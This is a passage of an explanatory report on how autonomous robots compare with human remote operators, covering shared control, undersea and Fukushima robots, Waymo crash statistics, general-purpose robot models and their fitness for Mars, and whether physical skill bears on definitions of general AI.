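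The weighted blend avoids this by giving the robot less influence when it disagrees with the person:

robot's share = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−6 cos θ</sup>)

Here θ is the angle between the two commands. The robot's share is 99.8 percent when both point the same way (cos θ = 1), 50 percent when they are at right angles, and 0.2 percent when they point in opposite directions, which gives the person almost complete control. In simulation this method succeeded 75 percent of the time.

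The robot's success on its own varies widely between tests, so its 8.3 percent is not a general measure of what π0.5 can do. In another simulation, its success fell to 22.9 percent when a packet of cream cheese was moved at least 15 centimetres from its usual place, while the two blends stayed above 93 percent. On CALVIN, a set of simulated kitchen tasks closer to the model's training, a version of π0.5 completed 91 percent alone. An expert operator completed 47 percent within the 12-second limit and 87 percent when given three times as long. A blend of the two completed 95 percent, with the operator giving commands in about 14 percent of the steps.

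### How good is the human?

Whether a robot beats remote control also depends on who has the controls and what they can see. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, beginners and casual users succeeded about a third of the time with the real arm. An expert in the same room as the robot succeeded every time at three other tasks: moving a marker, closing a drawer and opening a cabinet. The tasks and the view differed as well as the skill, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of practice. But an expert can leave software little room to improve the success rate. The best blend averaged 98.3 percent on the same three tasks.

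Changing the view can change how well the same operators perform. *SPOT* (Fang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten people controlling a humanoid robot through three displays. Each person attempted every task 20 times with each display. When they watched from outside the robot, they flipped a light switch in 8 percent of attempts. They succeeded every time with either of two headset views from the robot's own position.

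The newer headset display was wider and steadier, and operators could look around without moving the robot's camera. It cut completion times by 33 to 39 percent compared with a conventional headset display. The average time for the light switch fell from 18.2 seconds to 11.5. An autonomous robot that took 15 seconds would therefore beat these operators only when they used the conventional display.

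Even with a good headset, people operating a robot are far slower than someone doing the job by hand. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction*, Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues (2026) had two people use a humanoid robot on a working construction site to carry a hand tool about four metres and put it in a bin. This took 72 seconds on average, compared with 4 seconds by hand. Painting a sheet of paper took 149 seconds, compared with 47 by hand. The operator with virtual-reality experience was faster than the beginner at both jobs. An autonomous robot could match these operators and still be much slower than a person working by hand.

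Operators care about more than success and speed. In the drilling test, semi-automatic control nearly halved operators' reported workload. But in the study by Zhou and colleagues, a man with quadriplegia who was highly experienced with robot arms preferred full remote control. Shared control of the real arm cut his completion times by 15.5 percent without changing his success rate, but he found sharing control more work.

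### With and without a cable in the deep sea

For underwater robots, the practical kind of control depends on communication. A remotely operated vehicle has a cable that carries power, commands and live video, so a pilot on a ship can work its arms. An autonomous underwater vehicle has no cable, so it can cover long distances, but it has to operate mostly on its own.

Radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so an untethered underwater vehicle communicates by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. From 3,000 metres down, a message and its reply take about four seconds. That is similar to the delay to the Moon, but the link usually carries too little data for live video. Most of these vehicles therefore follow a survey route people planned, adjusting their depth and avoiding obstacles along the way.

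The 2018 search for the Argentine submarine San Juan used both autonomous and remotely operated vehicles. The company Ocean Infinity scanned the seabed with a group of autonomous vehicles, and people picked out promising objects in the data. A cabled, remotely operated vehicle then identified the wreck on camera. The autonomous vehicles were better suited to searching a large area, and the remotely operated one to examining a particular object closely.

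Sampling is starting to move towards shared control. In 2021, a team led by researchers at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution let scientists on shore direct a robot arm more than 1,000 metres deep in the Pacific. The scientists decided what to sample, either choosing targets in virtual reality or giving instructions in words, and software planned the arm's movements. This needed much less data than steering the arm by live video.

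### Fuel debris at Fukushima Daiichi

Radiation keeps people out of the damaged reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, but people still closely direct the robots that work inside. The three reactors that melted down after the March 2011 tsunami contain about 880 tons of debris, according to *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026). By October 2026, TEPCO, the plant's owner, had removed about 0.9 grams of it, roughly a billionth.

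It collected those pieces in November 2024 and April 2025 by pushing an extendable rod with a gripper into reactor 2. Two problems interrupted the first attempt before the November collection. In August, work stopped before the rod reached the debris because workers had connected the push pipes in the wrong order, and in September a camera failed. Smarter software in the gripper would not have prevented either problem.

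On 2 October 2026, TEPCO began inserting a larger, remotely operated arm. Operators will spend about half a year cutting away rails and cables with water jets and making 3D images of the interior, according to nuclear-news' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). TEPCO expects to start removing debris with the arm in 2027 and will probably remove several grams.

Remote control is also useful there for much more familiar jobs. In June 2026, TEPCO started using a remotely controlled crane to lift intact fuel from a storage pool in the same building. nuclear-news' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026) reports radiation of up to 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour near the pool. At 5 millisieverts an hour, a worker would reach Japan's annual limit of 50 millisieverts in ten hours.

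The case for more autonomy is weaker at Fukushima than on Mars because operators can see the result of a command almost at once. They also have years to plan each movement, and an arm that got stuck could block the only way in. But the full cleanup may need many robots working at once. 김 (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, reports that Japan's government and TEPCO plan to bring companies and universities together to develop AI-controlled drones, survey robots and pipe-cutting arms. TEPCO plans to start removing debris on a large scale in fiscal 2037. Autonomous debris removal is still only planned, and nobody has compared it with remote operation inside the reactor.

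### From falling humanoids to underground searches

The Fukushima accident also prompted DARPA, the US military's research agency, to hold a competition for disaster robots called the Robotics Challenge. In the final in June 2015, robots from 23 teams each had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting through a wall and climbing stairs. DARPA deliberately restricted communication, so operators could not steer every joint by video.

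Operators typically identified an object or chose a goal, and the software worked out the movement. Three teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, DRC-Hubo from South Korea, took just under 45 minutes. Many other robots fell over, but operator mistakes caused some of the falls, so software limits alone do not explain them.

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge shifted the emphasis from handling objects to exploration. In its final, in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, teams sent groups of walking, wheeled and flying robots through tunnels and caves. Rock blocked radio signals, so the robots had to explore while out of contact with their operators, and some dropped small relays to extend the network. One person on each team could supervise its robots.

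The robots had an hour to find 40 objects, such as backpacks and mannequins representing survivors, and teams scored a point only if they reported an object's position to within five metres. The two best teams each scored 23, which was impressive coordination for one supervisor, but their robots missed or misreported almost half of the objects. Neither competition ran the same robot under full live control for comparison.

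Disaster work in 2025 and 2026 still combines autonomous exploration with human decisions. In DARPA's Triage Challenge, which began in 2023, teams use drones and ground robots to find casualties and estimate their injuries so medics know whom to treat first. On their own, robots can search smoke-filled or unstable places more easily than clear a blocked door or move an injured person.

### Driving better than people

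Waymo's driverless taxis are the strongest case of autonomy beating people at a practical task. They also face tougher competition than the robots in the other tests, because human drivers sit in their own cars and have no communication delay. But Waymo compares its taxis with people driving other cars, so the vehicles differ as well as the drivers.

Waymo has compared its crashes over about 271 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the number expected from average human drivers in the same areas. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes. An 82 percent reduction implies that Waymo's cars had roughly 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Waymo also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, regardless of who was at fault.

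An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, supports the main result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes per mile, counting only the kind people usually report to police. *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

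The IIHS study was based on 64 crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles. According to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin. The Austin result is nearly meaningless because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance that would produce about two crashes at the study's average human rate.

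The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Beating that average saves lives, but it does not prove that the software drives better than an alert, careful person. Neither comparison covers freeways, because the IIHS left them out and Waymo uses crash rates for surface streets as its human standard.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. One had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

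Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. They would therefore not appear in crash statistics. A car can have an excellent record on roads that match its maps and still misread cones that close one of those roads.

Waymo's cars also get help from remote staff. When a car's software is uncertain what to do, it can send them a question and camera images. The staff can tell it whether a road is closed or suggest a path around an obstruction, but the software still drives the car and can reject the suggestion. This is supervisory control, mostly initiated by the car. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of these workers were on duty at a time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

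That ratio works only if few cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars stopped at dark traffic lights and sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to continue, even though the software could usually handle a dark junction. The requests piled up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

### Why the best arrangement may not work on Mars

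Robots have done better autonomously where designers could prepare for the conditions and where precision, speed or constant attention helped, as in drilling at a marked point or driving on mapped city streets. Expert operators have done better when they had a good view and enough time, and objects were in unfamiliar places. At sites such as Fukushima, people remain in charge because nobody yet knows what the robot will find.

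Sharing control helped most when the robot could make the right movement but had the wrong target. Occasional commands raised success so much in the study by Zhou and colleagues because a person could quickly correct the target and let the robot do the rest.

Those corrections worked because they arrived almost immediately. The delay between the controller and the arm was about 15 milliseconds in that study and 45 in the drilling study. The delay to Mars is too long for such corrections, so a robot arm there that reached for the wrong spot would have to detect the mistake itself.

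## What can general-purpose robot models do, and can they be used in space?

A general-purpose robot model is a neural network that can control a robot across many tasks. The best ones often succeed more than 90 percent of the time at household jobs they have trained on, and 60 to 80 percent of the time at jobs or on robots that are new to them. They could eventually take over Mars rover work that still depends on people, such as handling unfamiliar objects. But they need powerful computers and a lot of training data, and engineers have no good way to prove them safe. The learned controllers that have flown in space do much narrower jobs.

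### From camera images to movement

Most of these systems are vision-language-action models, like the π0.5 model that people corrected with a gamepad in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The company Physical Intelligence released a successor, π0.7, in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, list what the model takes in:

- views from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, with up to six frames from the last few seconds
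- the positions of the robot's joints
- an instruction, such as "clean the kitchen", and often the current step, such as "open the fridge door"
- sometimes, pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate model generates

A network with about four billion parameters, already trained on images and text, interprets all this. A smaller network then produces the movements. On most of the company's robots, the smaller network plans one second of movement in 50 small steps. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the network plans again from new images. The robot can therefore adjust its movements two or three times a second, and this behaviour is adaptive because nobody wrote the steps in advance.

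*MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) describes how the output of robot models has changed. RT-2, a Google model from 2023, predicted movements as tokens, the same kind of unit language models use for text. A later method, FAST, compressed these token sequences. π0 and its successors produce continuous movements through flow matching, which starts with random numbers and refines them over several rounds.

Flow matching helps when there are several good ways to do a task. If half of the demonstrators reach around the left side of a cup and half around the right, a network that learned the average movement would hit the cup. A network trained with flow matching can instead produce a movement that goes around one side.

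### Learning from people, then from practice

To create training data, people steer robots through tasks while a computer records the images, joint positions and movements. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded movements more likely:

goal = highest average of log P(next movements | images, joint positions, instruction)

When a robot learns by copying good demonstrations, a small error can put it in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, which makes the next error more likely. Ai and colleagues therefore also used clumsy demonstrations, failed attempts by earlier models, and recordings of people stepping in to correct a robot.

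The recordings used to train π0.7 are labelled with speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made an error, to stop the model from copying mistakes. When the robot works, its instructions always specify quality 5 and no errors. In a laundry-folding test, adding worse demonstrations could make a version trained without the labels perform worse, while the version trained with them kept improving.

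Trial and error can improve a model further. In Physical Intelligence's method, Recap, a robot practises a task and people correct some of its mistakes. A second network learns to estimate how much longer the task will take. As a simplified example, if the estimate drops from 60 seconds to 40 over ten seconds, the robot is ten seconds ahead of the first estimate, so training favours the movements it made in that time.

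Physical Intelligence first used Recap to train a separate specialist model for each task, then trained a single model, π0.7, on recordings of the specialists. According to the company's *π0.7* (2026), the single model matched the specialists' success rates at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and was sometimes faster.

### A language model that gives the orders

Another design separates planning from movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version, released in July. A reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 looks at the room, breaks a request into steps and calls a separate action model to carry them out. It tracks progress and can retry a failed step. Its tasks last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The Mars drives planned with Claude divided the work similarly, with AutoNav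 steering, but Claude could not respond to what happened during the drives.

The planner must detect when each step has finished, or the robot might try to pour from a bottle that is still closed. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3 percent accuracy at finding key moments in a task, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds.

The two designs overlap, because π0.7 can also take its steps from a planner. Told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then trained a planner on that person's instructions, and with it the robot did about as well as with live coaching, although nobody had demonstrated the movements.

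Live coaching would be as impractical on Mars as live steering. But engineers could coach a copy of the robot on Earth and send the resulting planner to Mars.

Early language-model planners were poor at controlling robots. In an October 2025 test called Butter-Bench, language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner and attempted tasks involved in delivering butter. The best model scored 40 percent, while people averaged 95 percent. Those models are now more than a year old.

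### How well do the models work?

Each laboratory chooses the tasks it tests its model on, so the success rates below show what each model can do but not which model is best. The GEN-1 results come from Generalist's *GEN-1*, and the Gemini results come from Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

| Model (2026) | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | Simple tasks, with one hour of robot data for each | 99% on average |
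| π0.7 | Tasks in its training data | Often above 90% |
| π0.7 | New tasks, or familiar tasks on a new robot | 60–80% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, with grippers | Inserting parts precisely | 89.6% |
| | Sorting tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | Picking up and placing objects | 74.2% |

Robots with fingers did worse than robots with simple grippers. Several of Gemini Robotics 2's results with five-fingered hands were below 50 percent, and Parada wrote that the company was still working towards human-level dexterity. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes the next model, released on 10 November, as having "human-level" dexterity, but this refers to the movements the hands can make, not how often they succeed.

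π0.7 also works in unfamiliar rooms. The researchers tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, with sequences of three to six instructions, and it did much better than its predecessors. It was also better at following instructions that went against its training. The training data always showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Earlier models struggled to do the reverse when told to, but π0.7 usually could.

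It is hard to know how new a task is to a general-purpose robot model. Nobody had deliberately recorded robots cooking with an air fryer, but after a long search the researchers found two recordings of a robot closing one. They argue that generalization means combining old skills in new ways. That ability would be useful on Mars too, but a robot there would also encounter materials unlike anything in a kitchen.

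### A tie with expert operators

The best direct comparison with live remote control involved folding a T-shirt. Ai and colleagues chose a pair of heavy industrial arms that π0.7 had never used to fold laundry. Ten expert operators, with an average of 375 hours of experience, made three attempts each. They had folded shirts with a smaller robot but never with these arms.

The operators succeeded in 80.6 percent of their attempts and π0.7 in 80 percent. Thirty human attempts are too few to detect a modest difference, since the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The operators' reported rate also doesn't match a whole number of successes out of 30, since 24 would be 80 percent and 25 would be 83.3 percent.

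The test was fair in that neither π0.7 nor the operators had practised on these arms, but the operators would probably have improved with practice. The arms were also awkward to steer, which gave π0.7 an advantage it might not have on a robot designed for remote control. π0.7 had adapted to the arms by gripping the cloth from directly above, whereas people using the smaller robot often tilted the gripper.

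The study does not show who was faster, because it measured success and progress, and the operators were told to concentrate on success. Generalist reports that GEN-1 is about three times as fast as earlier models, but Parada acknowledged in July that robots still needed to move faster. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes robots as slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

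### Tests that laboratories share

Shared tests usually produce lower scores than a laboratory's own tests. In early December 2026, the leading model on RoboDojo-Sim, a simulated test, had an average success rate of 36.05 percent, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). The model, from the Chinese company Manifold AI, ranked above entries from Nvidia and OpenAI. Simulated tests can be harder or easier than real work, so this score does not show how often robots would succeed at ordinary jobs.

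*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites several other tests. In RoboArena, researchers at different universities choose their own tasks and run two models on the same type of robot without knowing which is which. This makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects, positions and instructions in a popular simulated test. In 2025, models that had scored above 90 percent on the original test fell to zero under some of these changes, which suggests they had largely memorised the original.

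Long household jobs were also difficult in 2025. The BEHAVIOR challenge that year used 50 simulated household tasks, and the winning entry, built on π0.5, scored 26 percent even with credit for partly finished work. Models have since become better at long tasks. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced a memory system that lets robots do tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

### Why 99 percent may not be enough

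A success rate describes one attempt at a task, but a robot working alone has to succeed many times in a row. Suppose a job has 50 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of success, and one uncorrected error ruins the job. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing is:

0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.61, or 61 percent

GEN-1's 99 percent success rate is for whole simple tasks, so the same calculation gives a 61 percent chance of completing 50 of them without a failure. At π0.7's 80 percent success rate with the shirts, a robot would have an 11 percent chance of folding ten in a row.

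Recovery changes the result dramatically. If the robot notices and corrects nine out of ten errors, only 0.1 percent of steps end in failure:

| Errors the robot corrects | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Chance of finishing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 0.7% |
| Half | 78% | 8% |
| 90% | 95% | 61% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 95% |

Correcting 90 percent of errors therefore has the same effect as making the robot ten times less likely to fail at each step. But the robot has to notice the error and be able to undo it, which is possible with a dropped cup but not with a cracked rock.

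Real errors are also often related. A robot that misses an object because of a strange shadow may miss again for the same reason. Trying again then helps less than the table suggests, and the robot needs to change its method.

A success rate also helps estimate how much human help a robot needs. If a task takes five minutes and succeeds 90 percent of the time, a robot working continuously will fail about 1.2 times an hour. Somebody in a warehouse could reset the robot in a minute, but on Mars one failure could stop work until the next Martian day.

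### Too much computer for a rover

π0.7 runs on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds to plan each second of movement. The model that generates its goal pictures uses four more of these chips. One version of the H100 can draw 350 watts, while Perseverance's nuclear generator supplied about 110 watts at the start of the mission. Over a sol, that comes to about 2,700 watt-hours:

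energy for one hour = 350 / 2,700 ≈ 13 percent of the sol's supply

Five such chips at full power would use about 65 percent. The rover could run a model briefly from its battery but would have less energy for driving and science.

On Earth, a robot can be controlled by a model running on a computer elsewhere. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that runs the company's latest models in the cloud. The company's π0.7 model is trained to handle delays of up to 0.24 seconds, but a signal to Mars and back takes at least six minutes, so a robot on Mars would have to carry its computer or use one nearby.

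Smaller models may solve much of this problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reports that Multiverse Computing shrank π0.5 by 60 percent in December 2026. One version fits on a small Nvidia board that has 8 gigabytes of memory and draws at most about 25 watts. It scored 30.8 percent on the MolmoSpaces test, compared with 20.5 percent for the original, so shrinking a model does not necessarily make it worse.

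Radiation, which can corrupt a robot's memory, is harder to avoid. Perseverance is parked when it calculates its position, so it has time to repeat the calculation and catch memory errors. A moving arm would have much less time for such checks, and some errors could change its movement.

NASA and the company Microchip are developing a radiation-hardened processor that should have at least 100 times the computing capacity of current space processors. Ordinary chips can also work in space for a time. In November 2025, Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100 chip, which then ran a language model in orbit. But Earth's magnetic field partly protects nearby satellites, and many of them have more power available than a Mars rover.

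### Training for another world

Robots on other worlds have produced very little training data. In almost five years, Perseverance ground fewer than 60 patches of rock. On Earth, people can record more demonstrations than that with a robot in a day.

Newer models need less data for each new job. GEN-1 needed one hour of data per task. Parada reports that a smaller Google DeepMind model, designed to run on the robot itself, typically adapts to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. Engineers could record that many examples on Earth, using a copy of the spacecraft.

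But a copy on Earth works in stronger gravity than a robot on Mars or the Moon. An object dropped from one metre takes 0.45 seconds to land on Earth, 0.73 on Mars and 1.1 on the Moon. A model that has learned to pour soil or catch a slipping tool on Earth may therefore get the timing wrong on Mars or the Moon. The robot's arm will also bend less under its own weight there.

In orbit, pushing an object also moves the robot. If a free-floating 10-kilogram robot pushes a one-kilogram tool away at 10 centimetres a second, the robot drifts backwards at one centimetre a second. Simulators can reproduce this well because the physics is simple. Loose soil, which a robot on the Moon or Mars would often have to handle, is much harder to simulate.

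### How do engineers prove that it is safe?

When Perseverance's On Board Planner made a bad decision in testing, engineers could trace the decision to a particular rule and change that rule. A model like π0.7 has about five billion parameters and no list of rules, so engineers have to rely much more on watching what it does.

Showing that a robot rarely fails requires many tests. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 100 attempts, engineers would need about 300 successes in a row. For less than once in 10,000 attempts, they would need about 30,000, which would take about 104 days of continuous testing at five minutes per attempt. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests, and conditions on another world are especially hard to reproduce.

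A safer approach is to have conventional software check the learned model's suggestions. MLNav does this for driving: it ranks possible paths and keeps the existing safety check. For an arm, conventional software could limit its speed, its force and the space it may enter. These limits would prevent many collisions, but the arm could still pick up the wrong rock.

### What has flown

Researchers from Stanford and JPL used this approach on the International Space Station with Astrobee, the free-flying robot from NASA's ISAAC tests. Astrobee's motion planner starts with a rough path and repeatedly improves it until it stays within the robot's movement limits and avoids obstacles. The researchers trained a neural network to predict a better starting path. The conventional planner still refined that path, so a bad prediction would mainly make planning slower.

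The network cut the number of planning rounds by 60 percent for paths on which the robot had to rotate, and by 50 percent around obstacles similar to those in the network's training. This reduction is useful because conventional planning is often too slow on a spacecraft's computer. The network sped up Astrobee's path planning but did not enable the robot to do new kinds of work.

On 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory let a learned controller steer Astrobee directly. Researchers had trained the controller by trial and error in a simulator, varying the robot's mass and destination so that the controller could cope with differences in orbit. Astrobee is relatively safe for early tests because it is light and slow and astronauts are nearby. In October that year, researchers at the University of Würzburg used a similar method to turn a small satellite to a chosen angle, with no one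 nearby to help.

These controllers move a spacecraft with well-understood physics. None of them has to recognise an unfamiliar object, work out how to hold it, or follow a spoken or written instruction.

NASA plans to test more complicated handling with Fly Foundational Robots, a mission it announced in 2025 for launch in late 2027. The mission will put a commercial robot arm into low Earth orbit and let other researchers try their own software on it. The startup Icarus Robotics plans to begin with free-flying robots on the space station that people on Earth control, then use the recordings to train models. Researchers now have hardly any demonstrations of robots handling everyday objects in weightlessness, and these recordings would provide some.

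## Would matching human control be evidence of general artificial intelligence?

A robot that matched human control on one familiar mission would be weak evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because narrow programs already match people at parts of such missions. Success across many missions that its designers had not prepared for would be much stronger evidence, at least of general ability in physical work. The best-known definitions of AGI disagree about whether physical ability counts.

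### The argument and its premises

The case for using robots as a test of general intelligence can be put in three steps:

1. Remote missions demand perception, handling, planning, judgement and recovery from surprises, all together.
2. Engineering a robot for one mission cannot give it human-level results on other, unfamiliar missions.
3. So a robot that matches human control across unfamiliar missions has general ability.

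The first premise is true of a long expedition but not of every mission. OSIRIS-REx touched its asteroid for about six seconds, and an underwater survey vehicle may never touch anything. Perseverance's work needs all five abilities, but people supply most of the judgement and recovery. Separate programs drive the rover, schedule its day and choose some of its laser targets, and none can perform another's task.

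A collection of programs could still be general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends testing a whole system with its built-in tools, partly because the human brain also has specialised parts. To be general, the collection would have to cope with problems that none of its programs was written for.

Missions also leave many human abilities untested. A rover could do excellent geology without social cognition, the ability to interpret other people and respond appropriately, which Burnell and colleagues list among ten faculties they consider important for general intelligence.

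The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which has some support. People had to adapt Perseverance's driving software to steeper ground, and some robot models that did well on a simulated test failed completely when researchers changed the objects or instructions.

Missions that look unfamiliar often have a lot in common. Landers have matched pictures to maps to find their position on both Mars and the Moon. A company could keep adding narrow programs until few missions were really new to its robots. Or its engineers could rework the robots before each mission, in which case the general ability would belong to the engineers.

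Matching human control is more plausible as evidence of general intelligence if the missions are new to both the robot and its designers, and nobody redesigns the robot in between. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, defines "physical AGI" partly as the ability to act effectively across tasks, places and robot bodies, and to learn whatever is missing, without a redesign for each task. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its five-level scale. A robot at level 2 breaks an instruction into actions from a fixed library of skills, while one at level 4 copes reliably with a broad range of tasks it has never seen.

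Even with the stricter premise, the conclusion applies only to the kinds of ability that the missions test. A system can become extremely good at one kind of task without becoming generally intelligent. Stockfish, for example, plays chess better than any person but can do nothing else.

### Why a tie or a failure can mislead

Distance puts human controllers at a disadvantage because their information arrives late. A thermostat on Mars is better than a team of engineers on Earth at switching off a heater on time, because the engineers see the temperature too late. Perseverance's On Board Planner has a similar advantage. Matching a delayed human team may therefore show only the benefit of being on site.

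A failure can be just as misleading, because it may have causes other than a lack of intelligence. An intelligent robot might drop a rock because its gripper is weak, or choose a poor path because its processor is too slow to compare alternatives. InSight's engineers never got the lander's heat probe deep enough, but that doesn't show they lacked general intelligence.

Bayes' rule shows how much each result should change someone's mind:

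odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the result if the system is general / chance if it is narrow)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone is initially 10 percent confident that a robot's software is general. They think a general system would match people on several unfamiliar missions only half the time, because its hardware might be inadequate.

| Result | Chance if general | Chance if narrow | Confidence afterwards |
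|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people on a familiar mission | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Matches people on several unfamiliar missions | 50% | 2% | 74% |
| Fails to match them on unfamiliar missions | 50% | 98% | 5% |

Success on the familiar mission barely changes the person's confidence that the system is general, because a narrow system would probably have succeeded too. Failure on the unfamiliar missions halves that confidence. If human operators have already done the same jobs with the same robot, the hardware must be good enough, and a general system might succeed 95 percent of the time. A failure would then cut the person's confidence to about 0.6 percent.

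### Does general intelligence include physical skill?

Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's prediction that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". This became the coffee test, in which a robot has to enter an average American home and make coffee. It would have to find the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee machine.

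Robots have since made coffee. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes one that works in a busy kitchen, and TechSpot watched another, Memo, fill and tamp an espresso holder in a California kitchen. Wozniak's test is harder because nobody can prepare the robot for the particular kitchen beforehand.

Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, also includes a physical task. It asks when one system will meet several conditions. One condition, according to Mantic's text of the same title, is that the system can assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or do something equivalent, when given suitable hardware and human-readable instructions. In October 2025, forecasters estimated that a system would meet all the conditions by October 2033, and that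 "weakly general" AI, which needs no robot, would arrive by August 2027. The robot task does not explain the whole gap, because the harder question has other demanding conditions, such as a tough conversation test.

Other researchers do not require physical ability for AGI, though they think it makes a system more general. *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), ranks systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. Its lowest level of AGI is roughly equal to an unskilled person. "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people mean by the term, requires a system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. The researchers think that failing a test such as cooking in an arbitrary kitchen may show that a system is not AGI, but passing may not be enough to show that it is.

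Morris and colleagues note that most definitions of general artificial intelligence concentrate on cognitive tasks and that robots lag behind other AI. Machines may well fail a physical test because of this lag, but that is a poor reason to leave the test out. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls excluding physical tasks an unexplained choice, since they are no harder to specify than other tasks, and argues that ranking mental work above physical work is a value judgement.

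*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. The definition is meant to measure the mind rather than the quality of its motors and sensors. It covers ten abilities worth 10 percent each, including reasoning, memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent.

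Hendrycks and colleagues based their list on a widely used theory of human intelligence. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of that theory has 16 broad abilities, and their list leaves out the six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives sensory and motor abilities a high weight, and holds that a system without them lacks the full human range.

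The framework by Burnell and colleagues falls in between. It lists motor control and tool use among the abilities to assess, but leaves touch out of its detailed list because it is unclear how important touch is for intelligence.

The same robot could therefore count as a large step towards AGI or as almost irrelevant to it:

| Definition or test | Does it require physical skill? | What success across unfamiliar missions would add |
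|---|---|---|
| Coffee test | Yes | Strong evidence that the robot could pass |
| Metaculus question | Yes, for one task | Progress on one of several conditions |
| Morris and colleagues | No | A more general system, but not a necessary step |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Evidence about planning and vision, but no credit for handling |
| Burnell and colleagues | It is one ability among many | Evidence about several of the ten faculties |
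| *Physical AI* | Yes | Direct evidence |

More experiments will not settle this disagreement, because it depends on how AGI is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that generative AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition it considered, the claim held only under those based on task performance. The same systems did not qualify under definitions based on a profile of human abilities or on efficient learning.

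### Easy for people, hard for machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving around. The usual explanation of this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, is that sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while our ability to do algebra has had very little time to evolve. Walking feels easy because the brain does the difficult part without our noticing.

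*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) turns the idea into four possible causes that researchers can measure:

- People differ little at skills that evolution has refined in everyone, and a lot at newer skills such as mathematics.
- AI has far more data to learn from for some tasks than for others.
- People cannot explain some of their skills, so they struggle to teach them.
- Brains learn more from each example than AI does.

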